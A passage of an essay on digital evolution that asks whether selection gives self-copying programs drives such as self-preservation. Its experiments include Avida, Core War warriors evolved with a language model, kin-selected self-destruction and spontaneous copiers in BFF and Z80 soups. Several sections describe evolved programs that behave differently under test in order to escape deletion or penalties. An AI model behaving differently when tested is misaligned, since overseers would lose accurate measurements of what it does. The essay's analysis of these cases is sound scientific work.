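Ofria eventually found that the test environment was giving every mutant the same input numbers. Programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they appeared not to reproduce at all in the test. Avida deleted only mutants that copied faster than their parents in the test, so it kept these programs. In the population, where the inputs were different, they copied faster than before.

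Ofria then changed the test so that its inputs varied at random, as they did in the population. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Whether a program performed the tasks that gave it speed now depended on chance. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and if it got through, it could still benefit from it later.

Ofria finally succeeded by doing without a separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and, as the population ran, deleted any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

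### How far the story can be trusted

This is a first-hand account of something that went wrong during research, not a planned experiment. Lehman and colleagues collected such stories through mailing lists for researchers in the field and published 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They made the contributors co-authors, so Ofria is both the witness and a co-author. They describe the collection as fact-checked, but they don't mention anyone rerunning the experiments when they explain how they compiled it.

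The support for the stories varies. In one set of experiments, robots could signal with a light when they had found food. Lehman and colleagues cite published work for the experiments, but only a personal communication for the detail that some robots lit up and then hid behind the food. They also chose the stories for being striking and call them a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories are evidence that digital evolution sometimes gets around a researcher's intentions, but not of how often.

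Ofria told Discover much the same story in 2005, thirteen years earlier, so it is not a late embellishment. In the Discover version, however, the programs stopped processing numbers when they met the test's inputs, while in the later version they stopped copying. Stopping number processing would hide only the speed a program gains from tasks, whereas stopping copying would hide every possible improvement. Neither version includes the evolved code, the number of populations that behaved this way, or how much faster they became.

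I find it fairly credible that programs evolved to behave differently under test, because the claim needs only one true case and the steps explain how it could happen. But the story isn't enough to establish that such concealment is likely or would appear under a different kind of test. There were no comparison populations, and a reader cannot check whether something else contributed to the rise in copying rates.

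### How selection can produce concealment

Ofria meant to block selection for speed, but he blocked only programs that were fast in his test. Faster programs still left more copies in the population, so selection favoured programs that were fast in the population and slow in the test.

This works only if a program's behaviour depends on its inputs, which it easily can in Avida. In *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*, Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna (2023) describe one program run with different random inputs. In the first eight runs, it performed one set of tasks six times, a different set once, and no tasks in the remaining run. Such a program does not need a step that checks where it is. ISAL describes programs that evolved to succeed in two different environments while executing the same sequence of instructions in both. Other programs sense their surroundings and run different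 code accordingly. Ofria does not say which kind his programs were.

The concealment could have evolved in two stages:

1. A mutation makes a program stop copying when it receives the test's particular numbers. The mutant is not faster than its parent in the test, so Avida keeps it. If those numbers rarely turn up in the population, the mutation costs the program almost nothing there.
2. A descendant acquires a mutation that speeds up its copying. In the test it still stops, so the improvement does not show. In the population it copies faster, and its descendants spread.

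The first mutation would also protect every later improvement. This account is a reconstruction, but it fits Ofria's report that copying rates stayed level for a while before they rose.

Random inputs replaced the fixed numbers, but a program could still pass the test by luck. Suppose a task doubles a program's speed and the program performs it with probability *p*. The program has a 1 − *p* chance of not performing the task in a single test, and its average speed afterwards is 1 + *p* times what it was. A program that always performs the task therefore never passes, but one that performs it half the time passes half the time and then runs 1.5 times as fast on average. In a large population the same kind of mutation will occur repeatedly, so losing half of the mutants only delays the spread. Because Avida tested programs only when they mutated, exact copies of a successful mutant would not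 have faced the test again.

Another of the anecdotes shows why randomising is sometimes enough. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed their last result. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem because the networks had been relying on the order. In Ofria's case, a program could still pass by chance after the test was randomised. Tracking lines of descent fixed this by measuring how fast programs copied themselves in the population itself, so only those that were actually slow could pass.

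The programs never needed any information about Ofria or his purpose. A deleted program could not learn from its deletion, and the survivors had no record of it. The test affected the population only by determining which programs left descendants. Both versions of the story use or imply words such as "recognise" and "play dead", which describe the result well enough but suggest an understanding that the explanation does not require.

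No one rewarded concealment on purpose either. Ofria was trying to prevent the improvement it made possible, but he wrote the rule that made concealment useful, much as Ray's rules made it useful for a program to be short.

The case comes closer to self-preservation than anything in Tierra, because programs that behaved differently under test escaped deletion. But the behaviour was narrow, since a program that stopped copying when it met certain numbers would no longer have escaped once Ofria changed them. Copying rates kept rising after the change because programs with a different trait spread, and no individual program had to find a new way past the test.

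## Does the drive change when the selection pressure changes?

If drives come from selection, different selection pressures should produce different drives in the same kind of program. If programs came to protect themselves under any conditions, something about the machine, or about self-copying in general, would explain their behaviour better than selection does. A fair test keeps the machine and its language fixed and changes only what helps a program leave copies.

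Tierra and the usual version of Avida are of little use here, because their programs can hardly affect how long they last. In other experiments, researchers scored programs on survival, let programs help their relatives by dying, or raised the mutation rate.

### Scoring survival in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors and load them into a shared memory, typically a ring of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can start extra threads, which run different parts of its code side by side, and it can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code. One instruction, DAT, ends any thread that runs it, so a common attack is to scatter DATs through memory and wait for the opponent to run one. Other warriors copy themselves to many places, or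 search for the opponent's code before attacking. A warrior is out when its last thread ends, and the last warrior running wins.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help evolve warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Species, similarly, must keep adapting because their rivals do. Each run starts with one warrior. In the first round the system evolves a second warrior to beat it, in the next round a third to beat both, and so on.

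In each round, the software repeatedly picks a warrior from an archive, has the model GPT-4.1 mini rewrite it, and scores the new version in simulated battles. The archive sorts warriors by how many threads they start and how much memory they use. It keeps only the highest-scoring warrior of each kind, which stops one successful design from crowding out the rest.

Warriors score points by staying alive. A battle between two warriors awards two points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points. If both last to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other halfway through, the killer gets 1.5 and the victim 0.5. Killing earns no points by itself and raises the killer's score only because the killer no longer has to share.

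The researchers chose survival as the goal, so the winners' skill at surviving is weak evidence that selection produces self-preservation on its own. The prompt also asked the language model for changes that could improve performance, so the changes weren't random. Warriors don't have to copy themselves to reach the next round, because the software saves them. The winners' methods of surviving are more informative than their skill at it.

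### What the surviving warriors had in common

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people, with 1,000 rewriting steps per opponent. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human ones and beat or tied with 96.3%. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%, because it had adapted to one opponent.

Without evolution, a warrior written by the model beat 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average, and a set chosen by sampling eight attempts collectively beat 22.1%. The evolved set beat 89.1%, but it also came from far more attempts, so the gap between the two sets does not cleanly measure what selection added.

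They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. To measure general robustness, they tested the evolved warriors against 317 human-written ones and calculated the share that each beat or tied with. The average share rose over the rounds, whether new warriors faced only the latest winner or a longer list of past winners. The paper plots this rise but doesn't give its size in the text. The researchers' example warrior, which is not typical, beat 80.13% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4.41%.

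Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, judging by their scores against each human-written opponent, but their code did not become more alike. Kumar and colleagues describe the convergence in behaviour as weak, since it shows up only when they pool many runs. It fits the idea that the pressure to survive shapes what a program does but not how its code does it. All the runs used the same language model, so the model's biases might have contributed. But those biases would probably make the code converge too, at least if the study's rather coarse measure of code similarity could detect it.

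The best-scoring warriors tended to start many threads. An opponent has to stop every thread to kill a warrior, so extra threads work as spares. Among warriors with few threads, the ones that spread over more memory did better. These traits come much closer to self-preservation than anything in Tierra.

The Core War experiment has no comparison group in which survival didn't count toward a warrior's score. Kumar and colleagues did vary the number of past winners that each new warrior faced, which changed the opponents but not the goal. Raising that number from one to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77%. The experiment therefore fits the prediction that scoring warriors on survival produces traits that help them survive, but it doesn't test what would have evolved under a different goal.

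### When it pays to die

In some strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, a cell can destroy itself by bursting, which releases a toxin that kills any neighbour without the gene for resistance. The cell leaves no more offspring, but its resistant relatives have fewer competitors.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours such sacrifices. The American Genetic Association explains the idea in terms of inclusive fitness, which adds the offspring an organism gains for its relatives to the ones it has itself. A costly trait can spread if

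r × B > C,

where C is the number of offspring the organism gives up and B is the number its beneficiaries gain. The relatedness r measures how much more likely the beneficiaries are than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1 if they all carry it and the gene is otherwise rare, and 0 if they are no more likely to carry it than anyone else.

Suppose a program destroys itself before leaving two more offspring, and this lets its neighbours leave four more between them. If its relatedness to them, r, is 0.75, the gain is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is more than the two offspring lost, so self-destruction spreads. If r is 0.25, the gain is only 1 and the trait dies out. The gain equals the loss when r is 0.5.

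Goings, Clune, Ofria and Pennock (2004), in *Kin Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters*, modelled bacteria in Avida. A program could kill unrelated programs nearby, but only by killing itself. Programs that did this evolved, and then cheats evolved. The cheats were similar enough to the self-destroying programs to be safe from them, so they benefited from the trait without ever destroying themselves.

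### A comparison that changed one number

A later Avida experiment is the best-controlled test of the prediction. Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, added a self-destruct instruction that programs could acquire by mutation. In one version, a program that destroyed itself made the offspring of its relatives within two cells run five times as fast. In another, it made the offspring of nearby non-relatives run at a fifth of their normal speed. The system counted two programs as relatives if they differed in at most three of their 100 instructions.

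The instruction worked only 5% of the time, so most programs that ran it once survived and could still reproduce. The low rate did not affect the balance in Hamilton's rule, because it reduced the cost and the benefit equally.

In the control runs, the researchers changed only the multiplier, from 5 to 1, so self-destruction killed the program without affecting its neighbours. In both set-ups, they switched off Avida's usual rewards for logic tasks so that programs had no other way to gain speed. Each set-up had 30 populations, which evolved for about 2,000 generations.

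When self-destruction helped relatives, 12.52% of programs attempted it by the end, compared with 0.09% in the controls. When it harmed non-relatives, the figures were 7.11% and 0.09%. The rate in the controls is about what we would expect if mutation kept producing the self-destruct instruction and selection kept removing it.

Vostinar and colleagues also varied how similar two programs had to be to count as relatives. The table gives the share of programs that attempted self-destruction.

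| Differences allowed between relatives, out of 100 instructions | Self-destruction helps relatives | Self-destruction harms non-relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 10.32% | 7.11% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The paper gives two figures for helping relatives when three differences are allowed, 10.32% and 12.52%, and both are more than a hundred times the control.

With 100 differences allowed, every program counts as a relative. In the helping version, cheats receive as much help as anyone else, so r falls towards zero. Early in these runs, each act of self-destruction helped an average of about 18 neighbours that lacked the instruction, compared with about 5 when the limit was three differences. In the harming version, there are no non-relatives to harm. Self-destruction almost disappears in both versions, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

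The strictest definition of a relative has a drawback, because self-destruction then helps only exact copies. When the trait first appeared, each act reached about 7 neighbours under this definition and about 20 when three differences were allowed. Selection therefore favoured a definition loose enough to include many relatives but strict enough to exclude most cheats.

The researchers wrote the self-destruct instruction and the method for recognising relatives, so selection determined only whether the instruction spread. This helps test whether selection pressure sets the direction of a drive, because the same instruction was available to every population. It became common only where dying helped copies of it in other organisms.

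### Slow programs that survive mutation

Frequent mutation also changes what spreads. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) started 40 pairs of populations from 40 different ancestors. Both populations in a pair had the same environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other.

In 12 of the pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Wilke and colleagues then made the two programs in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 cases, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough, a result they called "survival of the flattest".

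The name comes from picturing evolution as a landscape in which height represents copying speed and similar programs sit close together. Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, described the fast programs as sitting on a high, narrow peak and the slow ones on a lower, broader one. A mutation moves a program a short distance across the landscape, and from a narrow peak that usually means a large drop in copying speed.

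An invented example shows how the slower program can win. Suppose each offspring carries an average of *U* random mutations, and each mutation is either fatal or harmless. The fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time the slow one makes 1, but 80% of mutations kill its offspring, compared with 40% for the slow program. The number of working offspring each leaves in that time is then

fast: 1.5 × e^(−0.8U)  slow: 1 × e^(−0.4U)

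At a mutation rate of *U* = 0.5, the fast program leaves about 1.01 working offspring and the slow one 0.82, so the fast program wins. If the mutation rate rises to *U* = 2 and the programs stay the same, the fast one leaves 0.30 and the slow one 0.45, so the slow program wins. The two leave equal numbers when e^(0.4U) = 1.5, or *U* ≈ 1.01.

The calculation leaves out the many mutations that are neither fatal nor harmless, and it ignores further mutations in a mutant's descendants. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain the general result with quasispecies theory. When mutation is frequent, selection acts on a cloud of related programs that keep mutating into one another, not on each program separately. The cloud with the highest average copying rate wins, even if the fastest single program belongs to another cloud.

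*Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) traced lines of descent and found one way that code evolved to tolerate damage. Instructions became more independent of one another, so damage to one was less likely to disrupt the others. This rearrangement often slowed copying somewhat.

The comparison is controlled, because the researchers changed only the mutation rate. Wilke and colleagues chose pairs with a large difference in speed to find out whether a much slower program could win, so the 12 cases do not show how often frequent mutation makes programs slower. In a larger experiment that supports the general pattern, Elena, Wilke and colleagues evolved 160 populations at different mutation rates and population sizes. Tolerance of mutation tended to increase with the mutation rate, according to a summary reproduced by ISAL.

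Tolerance of mutation protects a program's offspring, because the mutations occur in copying. It does not help the program itself last longer, so it is not a form of self-preservation.

### Slower copying as a defence

Parasites can also make slow copying an advantage. In *Nothing in Evolution Makes Sense Except in the Light of Parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) studied this in Stringmol, an artificial chemistry. Its "molecules" are strings of code that bind to one another, and some copy the strings they bind to. The researchers started with a hand-designed replicator. Short parasites appeared almost at once and spread because short strings take less time to copy.

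The replicators became shorter too, but they also evolved a way to slow down copying, which reduces the advantage of being short. Suppose a replicator takes 100 steps to copy and a parasite takes 50, so the parasite multiplies twice as fast. If every copy takes 100 steps longer, the times become 200 and 150, and the parasite is only a third faster.

In Tierra, selection mostly made programs copy faster, and parasites also spread because they were short. The contrast shows that whether rapid copying evolves depends on the surroundings, even though it seems like the one trait every self-copier should evolve. It does not isolate the cause, because the two systems differ in their languages and in how copying works.

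### Traits that outlast their usefulness

What earlier selection produced persists at first when the selection pressure changes. According to a summary reproduced by ISAL, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2007) moved Avida programs that could perform several computations to an environment that rewarded only one. The programs got better at the rewarded computation and often lost the others.

Most of these losses came from harmless or harmful mutations that built up. Mutations that helped a program were rarer, but they were disproportionately likely to destroy an unused ability. Some unused abilities survived, and a few improved. An ability's survival depended partly on how its code fitted into the rest of the program, since a mutation cannot easily remove code that a useful trait also needs. A population can therefore have a drive-like trait that nothing in its present surroundings favours.

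Selection can also leave a population worse off in the long run. In another experiment that ISAL lists, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured which mutation rate produced the fastest adaptation, then let the rate evolve. It settled far below the fastest-adapting rate in every setting they tried with Avida's usual programs. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so a low rate helps a program's immediate offspring even if it slows later improvement. In a simplified version where improvement never required passing through a worse design, the rate evolved close to the one that produced the fastest adaptation.

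### Self-preservation as one outcome among several

All these results fit the statement that selection favours whatever spreads copies, but that statement explains too little by itself because it would fit any outcome. If the programs in *Suicidal selection* had never destroyed themselves, someone could have said that staying alive spread more copies. The two best-controlled Avida experiments avoid this problem because they tested theoretical predictions made in advance, which could have turned out wrong. Hamilton's rule implies that self-destruction should fail when the benefit goes to everyone, and quasispecies theory implies that a slow program that tolerates mutations should win once mutations are frequent enough.

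Selection favors whichever tendency leads to more copies, whether that is self-preservation or self-destruction. This supports the claim that selection shapes drives, but it counts against the stronger claim that anything under selection will come to protect itself.

A more direct test would start the same Avida ancestor under three sets of rules. One would let programs leave more offspring by avoiding death, another would let them help relatives by dying, and the third would do neither. Vostinar and colleagues ran the last two. Core War is the closest example here of the first, but it runs on a different virtual machine, selects programs by an explicit score, and changes them with a language model instead of random mutation.

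## Can self-copying programs arise when nobody writes one?

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program written by a person. A critic could accept everything that evolved in them and still say that the basic tendency to make copies came from the programmer. On this view, the parasites and resistant hosts only got better at copying, which their ancestor could already do. The obvious test is to start without a self-copying program and see whether one appears.

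### Barricelli's numbers

The earliest attempt came almost four decades before Tierra. On 3 March 1953, as Dyson recounts in *Barricelli's Universe*, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli loaded the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with random numbers he had drawn from a shuffled pack of cards. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) replicated the work in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, and describe a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number.

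In each generation, every number moves by its own value, so a 3 goes three cells to the right and a −1 goes one cell to the left. If the cell it reaches held another number in the previous generation, it leaves a second copy, and that other number sets how far the second copy lands from the original cell. When two numbers collide in a cell, a further rule may change them, which serves as mutation.

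Suppose cell 10 holds a 3 and cell 13 holds a −1. The 3 moves to cell 13. A 3 on its own would only move, but because cell 13 held the −1, this 3 also leaves a copy one cell to the left of its starting point, in cell 9. The −1 moves to cell 12. The pair is now in cells 9 and 12, with the same spacing as before, and there is an extra 3 in cell 13. Each further generation adds another 3 in the same way.

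In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, Barricelli describes numbers that reproduced, mutated and adapted under simpler rules but never became anything more complex than numbers, so he chose rules that made them depend on one another. Under the new rules, numbers formed groups that reproduced together. Some groups could reproduce only beside a host group, and some repaired themselves after damage.

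Nobody designed these groups, but Barricelli wrote the rules that copy the numbers, and the numbers do nothing to get themselves copied. His experiments show that parasites can arise without a designed ancestor, but they don't address the critic's point about copying.

### Copiers by luck in Amoeba

In 1996 Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories reported that self-copying programs had appeared in Amoeba, a system modelled on Tierra. Its memory had 1,000 slots, of which 700 initially held random instructions and 300 were empty, according to a New Scientist article that Tyler (1996) quotes in *Modelling of abiogenesis*. Programs in Amoeba had to copy themselves, so the instructions for copying had to come together by chance.

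The odds depend heavily on how many instructions a copier needs. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes a version of Amoeba with 32 instructions, chosen so that a program would need nine essential ones to copy itself. If only one sequence of nine worked, a random string of that length would match it about once in 35 trillion tries (32⁹). However, colonies of copiers appeared whose members had only seven essential instructions each, because neighbours shared the pointers that determine which instruction runs next. A particular sequence of seven turns up about once in 34 billion tries (32⁷), roughly a thousand times as often. The true odds are different, since several sequences may work and a colony needs more than one member, but each instruction saved still makes a large difference.

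Luck was only part of the explanation in a later version, described in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017). Some instructions became more common than others before any copier existed. Short blocks of instructions then spread through memory, and some of these blocks combined into copiers.

### Random programs that overwrite each other

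Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, let random programs rewrite one another. Their main language, BFF, has ten instructions. These move two pointers along the memory, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of loops. A byte can have 256 values and the other 246 do nothing, so a random program of 64 bytes contains only 2.5 instructions on average. The system works as follows:

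1. The software fills a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each.
2. In each round, or epoch, it picks pairs of programs at random and joins each pair end to end into one string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the string from the first byte until the code ends or has read 8,192 characters. The running code can change any byte in either half.
4. It cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the soup, including any changes.

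The software never adds or removes programs. It occasionally mutates bytes, but a program can multiply only if running it writes its bytes over its partner's. One copier that emerged read its own code forwards and wrote it backwards over its partner's, and the copy still worked because the code was a palindrome.

To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how varied the soup's individual bytes were and how far a compression program could shrink the whole soup, then compared the two. Random bytes have about 8 bits of variety each and still take about 8 bits each after compression, so the difference is close to 0. If copies of one program fill the soup, the bytes may still have 4 bits of variety each, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is close to 4. In one comparison, the researchers looked for the point where this difference reached 1.

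They ran each of the following set-ups 1,000 times.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random programs, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one handwritten copier, with mutation | 128 | 22% |

The short runs tested whether copiers were already present at the start. The handwritten copier took over within 128 epochs 22% of the time. If a copier in a random soup did equally well, takeovers in 0.3% of runs would mean that only about 1.4% of the soups began with one, far too few to explain takeovers in 40% of the long runs.

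The runs without mutation are more striking because nothing random happened after the soup was filled. The starting bytes and the fixed pairings determined everything that followed, so any copier that was not there at the start must have come from programs changing each other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly through such interaction and self-modification.

### Finding a copier and spreading it

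Two years later some of the same researchers revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, could detect a copier directly instead of waiting for a takeover. Their detector runs a program next to random bytes, then runs whatever it wrote there next to new random bytes, and so on five times. It repeats this procedure on several separate strings. A program counts as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are consistently preserved.

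With this detector they compared a slightly different version of BFF with simply generating random programs.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
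| As above, with the value 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes the two pointers easier to place exactly one program apart. The advantage also held when the researchers mutated one byte in 200 at a time instead of generating whole programs afresh. With the best mixture of bytes, they found a copier after 1.9 million programs on average, compared with 950 million when all byte values were equally likely.

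Interaction therefore produces copiers more readily than blind guessing does, but less readily than guessing by someone who knows which bytes are useful. Copiers still need interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from assembling longer strings out of pieces they had copied earlier, copiers still appeared but did not take over.

Lewontin's conditions for selection require variants whose offspring resemble them, and little or nothing meets that requirement before the first self-copying program appears. Short fragments may spread earlier, as they did in Amoeba, but selection among whole programs begins only once one of them can copy itself. Selection can therefore explain why copying became common and how it improved, but not how it began. In BFF, it seems to have begun through trial and error.

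### When copiers also have to solve problems

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied the later improvement in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They used the instruction set of the Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor, in which copiers had already emerged in the 2024 study. Their soup held 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 grids. Each grid had its own formula to calculate, such as n² + n. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so the harder formulas require loops.

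Before an interaction, the software runs a program alone on three input numbers. A program that gets all three right interacts with probability 1, minus a penalty for running time, and any other program interacts with probability 0.3. In an interaction, the software joins two programs, runs them and separates them, as in BFF. A correct answer only makes an interaction more likely, whereas in Avida it speeds up copying. A program that cannot copy itself gains nothing from the extra interactions.

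Copying and problem-solving both evolved, but at first they interfered with each other. The earliest successful copiers, called Load–Push, used pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair loads two bytes, and the other writes them into the partner's half of the memory. Without a loop, the pairs have to fill all 32 bytes, which leaves no room for solving a task. As these copiers spread, the number of solved tasks fell.

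Programs built around the instruction LDIR later replaced the Load–Push copiers. LDIR copies a whole block of memory once the program has set the addresses and the length. The researchers' own test example needed only four bytes, which left 28 free for other code. A random mutation hits those four bytes one time in eight, whereas nearly every byte matters in a Load–Push copier. In direct tests, LDIR copiers survived mutation more often.

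LDIR copiers also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly. Cicala and colleagues conclude that the tasks sped up the change because an LDIR copier had room for code that earned it more interactions. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the tasks, because removing them also raised every program's chance of interacting to 1. Programs interacted less often in the runs with tasks, so more mutations built up between copyings, and this alone could favour copiers that tolerate mutation.

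The researchers then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Programs evolved a loop around a simpler instruction, LDD, which copies one byte at a time. These programs consistently replaced Load–Push when there were tasks, but without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

The penalty for running time had a different effect. In the standard set-up, a program that passes after *k* steps interacts with probability

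1 − 0.3 × k/512.

A program that uses all 512 permitted steps therefore interacts 70% of the time, and one that stops after 50 steps does so about 97% of the time. Programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. But a halt placed before the copying code would also prevent copying during an interaction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt only during the test. These programs halted when the processor register that held the test input was not zero, and during interactions that register was always zero.

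Cicala and colleagues provide better evidence for behavior like that in Ofria's account, where Avida programs stopped copying when they received his test's inputs. In 800 runs at eight penalty levels, this conditional halting became more common as the penalty rose, although the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is perfect). Halting saved the programs time and did not conceal anything that would have led to their deletion. Even so, the result confirms that selection can make a program behave differently under test when its inputs happen to reveal that it is being tested.

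When the software did the copying, programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation, so populations solved more of the hard tasks than when they had to evolve their own copying. Populations that had to evolve copying reached the same solutions by a wider variety of routes.

### What the designers still chose

In BFF and the Z80 soup, nobody wrote an ancestor or scored programs on how well they copied. Cicala and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but copiers also evolved without that reward. So the objection that a programmer must have written the copying into the first program is not true in general.

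A weaker form of the objection survives, because someone chose languages in which a copier can be short. Two of BFF's ten instructions copy a byte. In a version of Forth that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried, a single byte can copy itself into the partner. Self-copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run of that version, and programs that copied themselves whole built on the one-byte copier. The Z80's instructions came from Zilog rather than an artificial-life researcher, but the experimenters set the processor's registers to convenient values before each run. With those settings, a push writes into the partner's half and LDIR starts reading at the beginning of the program.

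The researchers' experiments with SUBLEQ show how much the language matters. SUBLEQ has one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. In principle it can compute anything the other languages can. The shortest copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. None appeared on its own after billions of executions. Yet when the researchers put a handwritten copier into the soup, copiers quickly and often took over, so a language can support copiers without producing one in a practical amount of time.

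An LDIR copier also needs little machinery of its own because the processor already has a command for copying blocks of memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts program worlds with the grid worlds of John von Neumann and Christopher Langton, where the basic rules are simple and the pattern being copied includes the machinery for building the copy.

### Why copiers persist once they exist

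The designers also chose a world with a fixed number of places in which programs can overwrite one another. Given that, the spread of copiers follows almost from arithmetic. Suppose a share *x* of the programs are copiers, each program takes part in one pair per epoch, and a copier overwrites its partner whenever it comes first, which is half the time. Suppose also that when an ordinary program comes first, it destroys the copier with probability *d*. The share in the next epoch is then, on average,

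x × [1 + (1 − x)(1 − d)/2].

If *d* is less than 1, the share grows until copiers fill the soup. If *d* is 0 and one of the 131,072 programs is a copier, copiers multiply by about 1.5 per epoch at first and pass half of the soup after about 29 epochs. In a real run, a lone copier can easily be lost before it has made many copies, which is probably why the handwritten BFF copier took over in only 22% of the short runs. The formula doesn't depend on what the programs are made of or what anyone intended them to do.

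The tendency to copy does not have to come from a programmer or a body. It should spread wherever things can turn other things into copies of themselves faster than the copies are destroyed.

But if spreading by copying were enough for a drive, neutrons and even some simple functions would have drives, and nobody would say they do. Barricelli pointed out that neutrons reproduce in uranium, since a neutron that splits an atom releases two or more others. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Walter Fontana in which small functions acted on one another and the whole population often became copies of the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. This function counts as a copier because it returns itself when applied to itself.

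The takeover by copiers is therefore weak evidence about drives, because it was almost inevitable in such a world. The later changes are more informative because they depended on the conditions. Without LDIR, programs replaced Load–Push within ten million epochs only if they had tasks to solve, and halting under test became more common as running time was penalized more heavily. Whether even these traits count as drives depends on how "drive" is defined.

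## Do evolved programs want anything?

The word "drive" can mean at least four things. A person's hunger involves all of them, so everyday speech rarely needs to separate them:

1. A trait that selection kept for its effect. The stomach produces acid because acid helped earlier animals digest food.
2. Behaviour that adjusts to a sensed state. A bacterium swims towards sugar by turning less often while the concentration rises.
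3. An inherited signal of good and bad that steers learning. Sweetness is rewarding to a rat from birth, so the rat repeats whatever brought it something sweet.
4. A represented or felt desire. A person on a late train pictures dinner and longs for it.

Selection has given programs many traits that persist because of their effects. A few experiments have also produced programs that respond to states they sense, and programs that inherit signals that steer their learning. No experiment has shown that an evolved program represents or feels a desire in the way a person does.

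### What a parasite's code is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied this idea to copying and selection, in what philosophers call the selected-effect account. In Neander's version, a trait's function is the effect that led selection to favour it in the organism's ancestors.

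Ray's 45-instruction parasite in Tierra fits the account well. The early end marker had no function in the first parasite, because a mutation had just produced it, but it gained one in later parasites because programs with the marker there were shorter and copied faster. The call to the copying procedure kept its old function even though it now reached a neighbour's code, because it still got the program copied. Crowding hosts out of memory was not a function, since parasites do worse when hosts are scarce.

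The selected-effect account of function requires a history of copying but no body or mind, so even a molecule can have a function. Spiegelman's RNA evolved resistance to a chemical, and on this account the altered part of the strand had the function of resisting it. But if a drive is simply a selected effect, drives require selection by definition, and no experiment could test whether they do.

Having a function is also different from pursuing a goal. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that animals carry out adaptations rather than aim at reproductive success as such. The parasite is a clear example, because it has no code for waiting or searching further away when no host is in range, as a program with the goal of copying itself might do.

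### Predicting a program by its supposed wants

Daniel Dennett thought that people ask for too much when they look for a real desire behind the behaviour. In what he called the intentional stance, we assume that a thing has beliefs and desires, work out what it would be sensible for it to do, and check whether it does that. People play against chess computers this way, expecting the computer to protect its queen, because they could not trace its code in time. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a thing's behaviour and captures a pattern that simpler descriptions miss, the thing has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

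One complaint is that this is too generous, since a thermostat would then count as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted something close to this and saw no sharp line between thermostats and people. Ned Block raised a more difficult objection to judging minds by behaviour. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would behave correctly without thinking, so what happens inside must matter too. Dennett's defenders can answer that such a table would be far too large to exist.

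We can make some progress on evolved programs without settling this dispute, because the intentional stance makes testable predictions. If a program wants food or copies of itself, it should often find a way to get them when its surroundings change. Assuming that it wants them should also predict its behavior better than reading its code does.

### Networks that keep a game going

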